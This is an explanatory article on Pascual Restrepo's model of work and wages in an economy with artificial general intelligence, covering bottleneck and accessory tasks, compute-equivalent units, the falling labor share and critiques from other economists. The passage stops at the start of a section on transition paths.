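# Bottleneck and Accessory Work: Pascual Restrepo's Model of Labor in an AGI Economy

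## The question Restrepo asks and the assumptions he starts from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do any intellectual work people can do. Economists have begun to ask how AGI would change jobs, pay and growth. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, considers an extreme case in which computers can do every job, including physical ones, and the world's computing power keeps growing. He asks what work people would still do and what it would pay.

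Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that people can go on working for positive wages, but that growth no longer depends on them. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more valuable if output is to grow without limit, and accessory work, which can stay as it is while the rest of the economy grows. In the long run, computers take on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some accessory work. In either kind of work, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power that would replace them. That value does not rise with the size of the economy, so wages no longer grow with output, and workers' share of national income falls toward zero. The title comes from the paper's closing lines, where Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that nobody would miss them in the AGI world.

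### The author and the drafts

Restrepo has spent most of his career on automation. His projects include a study of industrial robots in US labor markets and another on how aging workforces lead firms to automate, according to MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work. He wrote many of his papers with Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. Their 2018 article "The Race between Man and Machine" supplies some of the method for the AGI paper.

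Restrepo wrote the paper for a conference on transformative AI that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization, held at Stanford in September 2025. In their introduction to the resulting volume, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reprint their instructions to participants, which were to "suspend disbelief", assume that extremely capable AI exists, and think through what follows in one area. This helps explain why Restrepo does not argue that AGI is coming.

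The NBER issued Restrepo's chapter as working paper 34423. The publisher's table of contents lists it as chapter 9 of 16 in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press), followed by a comment from Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian. The NBER lists the book's publication date as September 4, 2026, while the Portobello Bookshop announced the hardback for September 21. The NBER's page for the chapter still labels it a preliminary draft.

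Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, since May 9, 2025. The disclosure appears in the October drafts but not in the July draft, which is rougher, with one section marked "Preliminary" and no acknowledgements. The tie matters less here than it would for an empirical study, because the results are algebra that anyone can check and use no company data. If an AI company's outlook had any influence, it would be on the choice of premises, and the editors had already asked every author to start from similar ones.

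"Accessory" and "supplementary" work are the same category in Restrepo's model. He changed the word between drafts but kept the formal definition. The draft of July 4, 2025, subtitled "Work and Growth in the Era of AGI", uses "accessory", as do his conference slides, which carry the later subtitle. The drafts of October 3 and October 22 use "supplementary", though the editors' introduction still uses "accessory".

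### Work as a list of tasks

Restrepo builds on task models, which he traces to work by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003. A task model lists the tasks that have to be done and specifies who or what does each one. In a hotel, the tasks might include taking bookings, cleaning rooms and keeping the accounts. Simpler models treat technology as something that makes workers in general more productive, whereas in a task model automation means that machines take over particular tasks. The people who did those tasks may then move to others they know how to do. The effect on pay therefore depends on the remaining tasks as well as the automated ones.

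For each kind of work, which Restrepo labels ω, the amount that the economy gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω).

Here L(ω) is the human labor in that work, with units chosen so that one person does one unit of work per period. Q(ω) is the compute that the economy assigns to it, measured in computations per unit of time. α(ω) is the compute requirement, the compute needed to replace one unit of human work in that task. Suppose bookkeeping has a compute requirement of 5. Then 20 bookkeepers and 50 units of compute produce 20 + 50/5 = 30 units of bookkeeping. If nobody knows how to make a computer keep books, α is infinite, the second term is zero, and the 20 bookkeepers produce 20 units however many chips the economy has.

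The plus sign in the equation reflects a strong assumption that, within a task, a person and the right amount of compute are perfect substitutes, and the AI system needs no human to guide or check it. If a doctor reviews a machine's diagnosis, the diagnosis and the review would have to be listed as two separate kinds of work. Under the equation, the millionth unit of bookkeeping also requires as much compute as the first.

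All the different kinds of work then combine into total output, Y, through a production function F:

Y = F({X(ω)}), where the braces stand for the whole list of work.

Restrepo assumes only a few general properties of F and does not specify how, for example, bookkeeping combines with farming or nursing. More of any kind of work always increases output. F is also concave, so as one kind of work expands while the others stay fixed, each further unit adds no more than the one before. And F has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. The slides describe F as giving "output or utility", so it can represent what people value as well as measured output.

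The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If one more bookkeeper would raise output by 7, the marginal product of bookkeepers is 7. In a competitive market that is also their wage, because a firm that paid less would lose them to a rival and a firm that paid more would lose money on them. Restrepo calls the marginal product of compute the value of compute and writes it as A. The labor share is the fraction of national income that workers receive. With constant returns, paying every input its marginal product uses up all of the output. Workers and owners of compute are the only claimants in the model, so owners of compute receive all the income that workers do not.

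Both inputs are limited. Each person has one type of skill, s, and the number of people with each type, H(s), is fixed, with no retraining or population growth. People with a given skill can move freely among a certain set of tasks but cannot do any others. No task belongs to two sets. In the July draft, Restrepo says he ruled out overlap to simplify the exposition. The scheme covers an economy with one universal skill as well as one in which every worker can do only a single job. The compute assigned to all tasks cannot add up to more than Q, the total that the economy's chips and data centers can perform. Compute has a price because of this limit, since a unit used for bookkeeping is unavailable for other tasks.

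### The two premises

The first premise is that the economy develops AGI. In the model, this means that for every kind of work, α becomes finite by some date and then settles toward a final value above zero. The dates can differ from task to task, perhaps by decades. Restrepo compares AGI to a recipe, with compute as the ingredient. An economy could therefore have AGI in his sense but make little use of it, because it knew how to do all work by machine but had too little compute. The definition allows no exceptions, so Restrepo gives work that seems to need a human presence, such as therapy, a high but finite α. It does not require an AI that improves itself or far exceeds human intelligence.

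The final value of α also stays above zero, so replacing a person always takes some compute, however much algorithms improve. This puts a floor under the value of human work.

The second premise is that total compute is finite at any date but grows without bound. Restrepo cites past growth and regularities such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He adds that his results only require compute to become large enough, not to grow at any particular speed. The model takes this growth as given, so nobody in it decides to build a data center or pays for one.

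Both premises also cover physical work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines that do it. Where necessary, he reinterprets Q as a bundle of computation and energy, so the compute requirement for plumbing includes the power that a plumbing robot uses. This keeps the equations unchanged but makes the second premise more demanding, because energy now has to grow without bound along with chips. Because Q is a single quantity with a single price, the model also cannot represent a world in which computation is plentiful while electricity or robots are scarce.

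### What computers can do and what it pays to have them do

Restrepo's first premise is that computers can eventually do everything. They won't necessarily do so, because compute is scarce and has other uses. He calls this distinction "Feasible vs Realized".

Suppose that one unit of compute, in its best use elsewhere, adds 2 to output, and that replacing a bookkeeper takes 5 units. Replacing the bookkeeper then means giving up 10 in output elsewhere. If one more unit of bookkeeping adds only 7, the compute is better used elsewhere and people do the bookkeeping. If it adds 12, some compute should move into bookkeeping. In general, compute should be used in a task only if another unit of that work adds at least A × α to output, which is 10 in this example. Once people know how to automate a task, α is finite, and the decision depends on A and on how much the work adds to output, both of which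 can change as the economy grows.

Restrepo counts a task as automated once the economy uses compute to do it, even if people continue to do the same work alongside the machines.

Press coverage has drawn a stronger conclusion from this distinction than the model supports. In the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Restrepo argues most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough to bother replacing. Restrepo himself writes of an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. The equations don't determine how much. They are equally consistent with an economy in which most present jobs are accessory and stay with people and one in which every kind of work is a bottleneck and computers end up doing some of each kind.

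### What kind of result this is

Restrepo's main conclusions are limit theorems. They describe what the economy approaches as time goes on indefinitely, given the two premises, and they hold for any F with the properties above. This generality makes the approach attractive, since nobody knows how the tasks of a distant economy will fit together. But the theorems don't specify how long the transition takes, and they are consistent with an economy coming close to the end state in thirty years or in a thousand. Restrepo does not estimate α for any occupation, and he quotes other people's figures for computing capacity only to give a sense of scale.

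The theorems also assume perfect competition. In equilibrium, compute and labor go wherever they produce the most, and each earns its marginal product. Restrepo chose this setting to bring out the basic economic forces. It leaves out unemployment, minimum wages, unions, and any company large enough to set the price of compute. The last omission is serious in a world where compute earns most of the income. Another chapter of the same volume, by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, deals with AI providers that have market power.

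A forecast would need more than Restrepo's model includes. In a more recent model, presented in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) choose numerical values for their production functions and for the pace of AI, allow for displaced workers who must search for new jobs, and trace the years from 2026 to 2030. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches almost 20 percent. Those figures could turn out wrong within a few years, but Restrepo's theorems cannot fail in that way because they make no claim about any particular year.

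## How bottleneck work differs from accessory work, and why all of it is automated

Restrepo classifies a task as bottleneck or accessory work by asking what would happen to its value if the rest of the economy grew forever and the task did not.

Let X(ω0) be the amount of some task ω0, and F′(ω0) its marginal product. The task is bottleneck work if, on every path where total output F({X(ω)}) grows without bound, X(ω0) or F′(ω0) does too. It is accessory work if X(ω0) and F′(ω0) both stay bounded on at least one such path. The two definitions are negations of each other, so every task is exactly one of the two.

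Restrepo's likely bottlenecks include producing energy, logistics, advancing science, feeding and sheltering people, and national security. His candidates for accessory work include hospitality, crafts, literature, design, customer support and the work of judges. He adds academic economists, whose work he thinks is unlikely to become ever more valuable. His July draft also mentions fine dining, religious and civic organizations, and nature preservation groups. These are all illustrations, since the boundary depends on what future people want, how they produce it, what alternatives they have and what dangers they face. Press accounts have blurred the lists a little. For example, Lichtenberg counts academic research as accessory, although Restrepo puts advancing science among the bottlenecks.

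Benzell and Fradkin say that one of the main comments at the NBER conference was that Restrepo should rename the concept of a "bottleneck" (*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast Justified Posteriors). People there took a bottleneck to be a small step that AI cannot complete by itself, such as supplying a bank account number. Restrepo uses the word to describe a task, regardless of who does it, so energy production would still be bottleneck work if machines did all of it.

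### A test with one fixed task

A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function makes the definitions concrete. Let X0 be the amount of one task, which stays fixed, and let Z be all other work, which grows without limit. With a weight a between 0 and 1, output is

Y = [a·X0^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other work can replace the task. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs the task and other work in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is infinite, one can replace the other at a constant rate. When σ = 1, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = X0^a · Z^(1−a).

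Differentiating output with respect to X0 gives the task's marginal product:

a(Y/X0)^(1/σ).

Multiplying this by X0 and dividing by Y gives the task's share of income, a(Y/X0)^(1/σ − 1). The results below follow from these two expressions and the definitions, provided that no computer can ever do the task, people supply a fixed amount of it, and they earn its marginal product.

| Elasticity σ | Class | Output | Wage in the task | Task's share of income |
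|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Bottleneck | Stalls | Levels off | Goes to 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Bottleneck | Grows without limit | Rises in step with output | Constant |
| Above 1 but finite | Bottleneck | Grows without limit | Rises without limit, more slowly than output | Goes to 0 |
| Infinite | Accessory | Grows without limit | Flat | Goes to 0 |

When σ is below 1, increasing the other work eventually adds almost nothing to output. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.1, output cannot exceed ten times X0, however large Z becomes. The people who do the task end up with nearly all the income, but that income no longer grows.

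A task with a finite σ above 1 is a bottleneck because its wage has no ceiling as output grows, even though its share of income shrinks toward zero. If output grows 10,000-fold while the amount of the task stays fixed, the wage rises 100-fold when σ is 2 and tenfold when σ is 4. The economy could grow forever without the task in either case, since the term in Z can sustain growth by itself.

The formal definition of a bottleneck therefore covers more work than the examples suggest. Restrepo describes bottlenecks as "mission critical" and accessory work as work whose reduction people would not regard as an absolute crisis. If hospitality had a σ of 5, keeping it fixed would cause no crisis, but it would still be a bottleneck by his definition. The hope that people will keep much of today's work to themselves depends on a stricter condition, that the value of this work stops rising as everything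 else grows.

By Restrepo's definition, a task in a CES function is accessory only if σ is infinite. On the podcast, Benzell instead calls work a bottleneck if σ is 1 or less and accessory if σ is above 1. His rule identifies the tasks whose share of income vanishes, which is a different property. On his reading, people might keep doing a task with a σ of 2 forever, but by Restrepo's definition it is a bottleneck that computers eventually take on.

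### Accessory work without perfect substitutes

If accessory work required perfect substitutes, there would be little of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter, give an example that avoids this. They use a Kimball aggregator, which defines output indirectly:

1 = Σ K(X(ω)/Y), with the sum running over all tasks.

K is an increasing, concave function with K(0) = 0 and K(1) = 1. Its slope at zero is finite, unlike that of a CES function with a finite σ, so one more unit of a task has limited value however small the task becomes relative to output. The economy can grow forever by expanding any single task while the others, and their marginal products, stay bounded. Every task is therefore accessory, even though none is a perfect substitute for another.

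A simple case has two tasks and K(x) = log₂(1 + x). When the economy does equal amounts of both, one more unit of either adds about 1.2 to output. If X1 then grows while X0 stays fixed, output approaches X1 + 2·X0, and the marginal product of the fixed task rises from about 1.2 toward a limit of 2.

Accessory work can stay with people only when automating it takes a large enough amount of compute relative to its limited value. Suppose computers need one unit of compute to do a unit of the growing task, so each unit of compute eventually adds 1 to output. If a unit of the fixed task takes 3 units of compute, automating it would give up 3 units of output elsewhere to gain at most 2, so people go on doing it alone. If it takes 1.5 units, computers eventually do some of it too.

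### Why computers take on every bottleneck

Restrepo's Proposition 1 is that all bottleneck work is automated. He proves it by contradiction, starting from the assumption that people alone go on doing some bottleneck task forever.

1. Output grows without bound. The economy could always divide its compute equally among all N tasks, which would produce Q/(αN) units of each. With constant returns, output from this plan grows in proportion to Q once the compute requirements have settled, and Q has no limit. The best available plan produces at least as much.
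2. The number of people who can do the task is fixed, so the amount of it cannot grow without bound. By the definition of a bottleneck, its marginal product must do so instead.
3. Doing one more unit of the task by computer means giving up A × α of output elsewhere. The compute requirement α settles at a finite value. Once every task's α has settled, the value of compute, A, cannot rise either, because F is concave and extra compute goes to uses that are no more valuable than the existing ones. The cost of automating the task therefore has a ceiling.
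4. The task's marginal product has no ceiling, so at some date it exceeds that cost. Moving compute into the task would then raise output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so people cannot still be doing the task alone.

In the earlier bookkeeping example, an extra unit of bookkeeping by computer costs 10 when A is 2 and α is 5. Suppose there are 20 bookkeepers, σ is 2 and a is 0.5. The marginal product of bookkeeping is then 0.5 × √(Y/20), where Y is output. When output is 3,920, the marginal product is 7, which is below the cost of using compute, so people do all the bookkeeping. The marginal product reaches 10 when output is 8,000. Above that level, the economy also uses compute for bookkeeping, and the extra supply keeps the marginal product from rising above 10.

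### Why comparative advantage does not prevent this

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, however, seems to imply that people would keep some work to themselves. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on the goods it gives up less to make than the other does. The same reasoning seems to apply if AI systems are in effect another country that people trade with.

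Restrepo's slides pose the problem with bread and wine, and adding numbers helps to answer it. Suppose that everyone wants bread and wine in equal amounts, and that a person can make either one loaf or one bottle a day, while computers need one unit of compute for a loaf and four for a bottle. Making a bottle means forgoing one loaf if a person does it and four if computers do, so people have the comparative advantage in wine. Complete specialization works well with 100 people and 100 units of compute, because people make 100 bottles and computers make 100 loaves.

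With a million units of compute, the same division of labor would yield a million loaves but still only 100 bottles, so almost all the bread would be useless. The economy does far better if computers make 200,080 loaves and 199,980 bottles and people add their 100 bottles. Comparative advantage still leads all the people to make wine, but it no longer keeps computers out of winemaking.

This is consistent with Ricardo. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's two-country, two-good example implies that at least one country specializes, but not necessarily both. A large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price. In an AGI economy, the AI systems are the large country, and they keep growing while the human country does not.

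### Work that only people can do

The proof fails for a task whose α is infinite. Many people would put therapy or nursing in that category because patients want a human being. Restrepo gives such work a high but finite α because he thinks enough compute can make up for the lack of a "human touch". He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never tires. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist, or deny a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it.

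A high α can postpone automation for a very long time. If replacing a bookkeeper took 500 units of compute instead of 5, output in the example would have to reach 80 million, 10,000 times the earlier threshold, before computers did any bookkeeping. The proposition would still hold in the limit, but people might do all the bookkeeping for centuries.

The reply is persuasive for work that people value for its results, such as most medicine, but weaker where the human is part of what people want. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators watch for their struggle and achievement. Benzell offers a Jewish ritual, the pidyon haben, in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin suggests that a virtual kohen could collect the money, but Benzell answers that a human rabbi would decide whether the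 payment counted. More compute would not settle that question, so α is infinite as long as the rabbi rejects the payment.

Even then, Restrepo's conclusions could fail only if the task is also a bottleneck. The ritual probably isn't one, because the number of firstborn sons depends on the population and the fee is a fixed weight of silver. Unless silver keeps getting more expensive, the payments will be a shrinking share of a growing economy.

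Restrepo takes up the harder case of sport on his last slide. He argues that human performers must compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that work with only cultural value is unlikely to be a bottleneck. In his view, star performers' earnings reflect how a culture distributes income and status. His example is the American football star Tom Brady, who "would be a poor Colombian". He adds that even an art form of infinite value would bring growing wages to only a few people.

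Competition from AI entertainment is a reason to expect a high σ, but with any finite σ athletes' wages would still rise without limit. They stay bounded only if the value of more sport levels off, as in the Kimball example. Fradkin suggests why it might when he says that the world needs only so many live music performances. The point about a select few concerns only who receives the money. If σ were exactly 1, a handful of performers would collect a constant fraction of all income however large the economy became, so labor's share could not fall to zero.

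Thompson and colleagues do not think athletes are a serious problem for the theory, because growth does not require machines to do everything. They propose a weaker definition, under which AGI exists once computers can do some set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit. They believe most of Restrepo's insights would survive the change. The growth results would survive, but his ceiling on wages requires a further condition. For example, an economy with one human-only task and a σ of 2 meets the weaker definition, yet wages in that task rise forever. To keep the ceiling, the definition would also have to require that tasks outside the set have bounded marginal products. Thompson and colleagues mention this condition in their discussion but leave it out of the definition.

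### Human verification as the last bottleneck

Athletes and priests are a small part of the workforce. A human-only bottleneck that ran through the whole economy would matter much more. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reply directly to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed". They argue that verification is such a bottleneck, because as AI agents do more work with less instruction, someone has to check whether they did what people wanted.

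In their model, the cost of checking a task equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for mistakes to show, divided by the expert's experience. A faulty computer program may fail in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to become apparent. More compute makes the work cheaper but does little to shorten that wait. Machine labor contributes to output only as far as people can afford to verify it. The rest uses resources to produce work that scores well on the available measures but does not do what people intended.

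Catalini and colleagues combine human steering and checking with all other labor through a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets σ to 1. If checkers earned their marginal product, they would keep a constant share of income and their wages would grow with output, so Restrepo's results on wages and labor's share would both fail. But the constant share follows from the function, which they chose for tractability. They also write that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value AI can create. A Cobb-Douglas function has no such cap as long as the amount of verified machine work keeps growing. Output would stall only if σ were below 1, or if the verifiable share of machine work fell as fast as the total rose.

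In Restrepo's framework, checking is a task like any other, and Proposition 1 applies to it if computers can do it with finite compute. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checks AI poorly because the two tend to share blind spots, so a firm's checking costs could fall while undetected errors multiply. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is large but do not estimate. Shared blind spots are a good reason for caution about automated checking, but they do not show that α is infinite. A checker that had a different design, or used far more compute on each case, might catch what the original system missed.

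Parts of Catalini and colleagues' own account suggest that machines will take over much of this checking. When experts review AI output, their corrections, labels and audit logs become training data for their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, any check that people can reduce to a measurable test also becomes ordinary work that machines can do. People are left to verify only what machines cannot yet check, and that remainder can keep shrinking. In some fields, including protein folding and mathematical proof, checking an answer is already much easier than finding it.

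Their case is stronger on responsibility. Catalini and colleagues expect people to go on choosing between conflicting values and accepting liability when systems fail. If law or custom requires a person to do this, computers cannot replace that person, just as they cannot replace the kohen. The economic effect then depends on how much human time this takes as output grows. If one person can answer for any amount of machine work, the task is accessory and Restrepo's conclusions stand. If every additional transaction needs a few minutes of human attention, σ is below 1 and growth eventually stops, which would give governments a strong reason to relax the rule.

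## What happens to wages and the labor share

Once computers do some of every bottleneck task, employers can always choose between a worker and a known amount of compute for those tasks, which limits what the worker can earn. Restrepo derives the limit by measuring people and computers in the same unit.

### One pool of labor and compute

In the simplest case, computers do some of every task. The economy then gets L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω) of each task done, which is the same as

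[Q(ω) + α(ω)·L(ω)] / α(ω).

The part in brackets is the task's total input, measured in units of compute. If replacing a bookkeeper takes 5 units, 20 bookkeepers count as 100. Compute can move freely between tasks, so the economy in effect divides a single pool among them. The pool is all the compute, Q, plus the compute it would take to replace all the labor. With constant returns, doubling the pool doubles output, so output equals the pool times a constant, A, which is the value of compute.

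People add most to the pool by doing whichever of their possible tasks has the highest compute requirement. Restrepo calls that requirement the compute-equivalent units, or CEU, of their skill. With H(s) people of each skill s, output is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)).

In Restrepo's model of an AGI economy, output depends on the sum of labor and compute, so another data center doesn't make workers more productive. Before AGI, the two might instead multiply each other, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, so that more machines raised each worker's productivity.

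Accessory work that people keep to themselves contributes a second term, N. Restrepo's Proposition 2 is that output approaches

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)) + N.

The sum now covers only workers whose most compute-intensive task is also done by computers, and N is what everyone else contributes. N can rise for a while as compute grows, because the work that people keep may become more valuable. But it cannot exceed the value of the compute needed to replace those people, or computers would take over the work. Since N never falls as compute grows and cannot exceed this limit, it converges to a constant.

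### What each group earns

Under Restrepo's Proposition 4, workers who compete with computers in whichever of their tasks takes the most compute earn A × CEU. Other workers earn less, but if they can do some task that computers do, the compute they would save by doing it sets a minimum for their pay.

Suppose there are three tasks, and output is

Y = √(X1·X2) + X3.

Replacing one worker takes 1 unit of compute in task 1, 4 in task 2 and 10 in task 3. Each task has 100 workers, who cannot do the other tasks. Before AGI there is no compute, so output is √(100 × 100) + 100 = 200, and all of it goes to workers.

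With AGI, output is highest when half of the pool goes to task 1 and half to task 2. Eight units of compute then produce 4 units of task 1 and 1 unit of task 2, which yield √(4 × 1) = 2 units of output. The value of a unit of compute, A, is therefore 2/8 = 0.25. The workers in these two tasks count as 100 + 400 = 500 units of compute, and output is 0.25(Q + 500) + 100 once Q reaches 300.

| Task | Compute to replace a worker | Wage before AGI | Value of that compute | Wage in the limit |
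|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

Total pay rises from 200 to 225, but the first group's pay halves while the second group's doubles. The two groups were equally productive before AGI, and now their pay differs fourfold because the second group is four times as expensive to replace. If workers in the first group could also do task 2, they would all switch to it and earn 1.

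Only people do task 3, because another unit of it is worth 1, while the compute needed to produce that unit is worth 2.5. Strictly, all three tasks are accessory by Restrepo's definition, since output could also grow through task 3 alone. But each unit of compute adds 0.25 to output in tasks 1 and 2 and only 0.1 in task 3, so growth comes from tasks 1 and 2.

A different compute requirement can change which work stays human. If replacing a worker in task 3 took 3 units of compute instead of 10, each unit of compute would add a third of a unit of output there. Computers would then do some of tasks 1 and 3, and only people would do task 2.

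If pay follows compute requirements, the pay ranking of today's occupations could also change. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies an old observation from robotics that machines need enormous amounts of computation to see, move and handle objects, but relatively little for mathematics and logic. A plumber might therefore have a higher CEU than a mathematician. The note presents differences in the compute needed to automate tasks as a departure from Restrepo, although his α already varies by task. It also concedes that a high but finite compute requirement only delays the fall in labor's share, as long as compute keeps growing.

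### The labor share and the supply of compute

Workers in the example earn 225 however much compute there is. When Q is 4,500, output is 1,350 and labor's share is 16.7 percent. When Q is 499,500, output is 125,100 and the share is about 0.2 percent. Restrepo's Proposition 5 generalizes this: labor's share cannot exceed

Σ CEU(s)·H(s) / [Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)],

where the sum covers all workers. This ceiling goes to zero as Q grows. In the example it is 25 percent at the smaller Q and 0.3 percent at the larger one.

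The paper's title follows from the same arithmetic. Before AGI, output would fall by half if half of the workers in every task stopped working. When Q is 499,500, it would fall by about 0.1 percent.

Restrepo measures compute in flops, or floating-point operations per second. He puts the world's present capacity at 10^21 flops and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. He estimates a human brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^18 flops, though elsewhere in the paper the lower figure is 10^16. About 8 billion people would then have a combined capacity of 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 flops. If compute reached 10^54 flops, labor's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

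Machines still have far less computing capacity than humanity. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so all 20 million could perform about 4 × 10^22. Humanity's combined capacity is 200 to 200,000 times that, so Restrepo's ceiling on labor's share is still above 99 percent and does not yet limit that share.

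Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match humanity's total in roughly 5 to 11 years, but Epoch warns that rapid growth in spending may not last beyond 2026. The comparison is also loose because a brain's processing rate is a poor guide to CEU. A program can do payroll with a tiny fraction of a brain's operations, while the superhuman therapist Restrepo imagines might need far more than a brain's.

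In his Fortune article, Lichtenberg gives 10^18 flops as the capacity of "all human brains combined", but this is Restrepo's upper figure for one brain. The error understates humanity's capacity by a factor of about 8 billion and reverses the comparison with machines. If Lichtenberg's figure were correct, machines would already have 40,000 times humanity's capacity.

Labor's share can remain substantial for a long time even if it eventually approaches zero. Benzell thinks it more than 90 percent likely that the share will fall very far within a century of AGI, from about 60 percent today to perhaps 5 to 20 percent. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that it will drop below 1 percent in that time.

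### The no-AGI zone

Labor's share of income can fall without lowering pay if total income grows. Restrepo proves in his model that total wages never fall below their level in an economy with no compute and no automation (Proposition 6). For the proof, he imagines a "no-AGI zone" where some people go on living and working as before.

If one worker from each task in the example moved to the zone, the three would produce √(1 × 1) + 1 = 2, the same output per person as in the old economy, because returns to scale are constant. The AGI economy would lose their marginal products, 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. If it lost less than 2, the move would raise total output, which perfect competition rules out. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AGI.

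The zone only has to be possible, not actually exist, for the proof to set a floor under total wages at every date. Individual groups can still lose, as the halved wage in task 1 shows, because the zone needs workers from all three tasks and the proof compares only their combined pay.

The proof also doesn't show that full automation would keep wages above today's level. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today would start from partial automation. Suppose that in the example computers can do task 1 but not task 2, and that Q is 1,500. All the compute goes into task 1, which makes task 2 so valuable that its workers earn 2 each, and total pay is 312.5. Once computers can do task 2 as well, total pay drops to 225. That is still above the original 200, as Restrepo proved, but 28 percent less than workers earned under partial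 automation.

The difference in starting points also explains why *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that full automation makes wages collapse. Its model has labor and capital instead of labor and compute, and its tasks are strong complements. As machines take over more tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, and at first plentiful capital makes their work very valuable. Wages then fall as too few human tasks remain to keep labor scarce. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labor, the wage bill drops by about 85 percent from its peak.

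In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, however, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. They find a fall because they measure from the peak wage, which occurs under partial automation, while Restrepo measures from the wage with no automation. The two results are consistent, and Korinek and Suh's is more relevant to people who earn wages now.

### Land, energy and political power

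Wages can fall below even the original level if production needs something that neither people nor computers can supply, such as land or minerals. The no-AGI zone would then have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Benzell compares Restrepo's argument to the old idea that anyone can live off the forest, which might not hold if a powerful AI needs the wood first. He also worries that investors would stop paying for the equipment and training that make people productive. The model cannot show this because compute is its only form of capital.

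Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when resources are scarce, but he replies that AGI could expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise. The reasoning is the same as before, except that people in the zone take a proportional share of the land with them, so the AGI economy gives up rent as well as wages.

Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their model, and in one simulation it receives 10 percent of income. Suppose output is initially 100, with 90 going to workers and 10 to the resource's owners. If adding machines then increases the combined supply of labor and machines a thousandfold, their formula implies that workers' pay falls to about 45 while rent rises to about 5,000. The total of wages and rent grows, as Restrepo says it must, to about fifty times its initial level, but people who live only on wages lose half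 their income.

Restrepo replies that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of society as a whole, but land is owned far less equally than labor. His reply therefore shows that there would be enough income to compensate workers, but not that they would receive it. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's results on wages and growth require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

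They also doubt that workers would go on earning their marginal product. If owners of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that determine who gets what. Workers would have little leverage, since in the example even a strike by half of them would reduce output by only 0.1 percent. The no-AGI zone would not help workers if the owners could keep them off the land.

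### Sharing the income and finding a purpose

Restrepo suggests two ways to share the income from compute. Governments could redistribute it through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land or natural capital, and distribute the returns broadly. He does not work out either proposal. In the example, when Q is 499,500, owners of compute receive 124,875, so a tax of about 0.2 percent on that income would raise enough to double workers' income. Such a tax would not reduce output in Restrepo's model, because compute grows regardless of what its owners earn. In practice, a high tax could discourage owners from building data centers.

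Restrepo writes that work has given people recognition as well as income, because they knew their efforts improved other people's lives. Money would not answer what he calls the question of meaning and purpose. In his July draft, he asks whether people would still choose to work if their work made no difference, or would step aside and look for fulfillment elsewhere.

Losing people's work would make "no difference" only relative to the size of the economy. In the example, losing half the workforce reduces output by 100 units before AGI and by 112.5 afterward. People's work adds slightly more than it used to, although a much richer society would feel the loss less. The people who benefit directly from someone's work might still miss it. Fradkin imagines people making art for one another, and valuing it because a person made it, while AI systems explore the universe and find cures for cancer.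 Thompson and colleagues note that many people also want work for its own sake, as a way to create and learn. Restrepo's production function leaves this out because it includes only what the work produces.

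## How the economy gets there and how fast it grows

In the long run, wages in Restrepo's model depend on how much compute it takes to replace each worker. Their path until then depends on whether the economy is short of compute or of methods for using it. Restrepo analyzes two extreme cases. In the first, people know how to automate a task long before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. In the second, compute is plentiful, and computers take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it.

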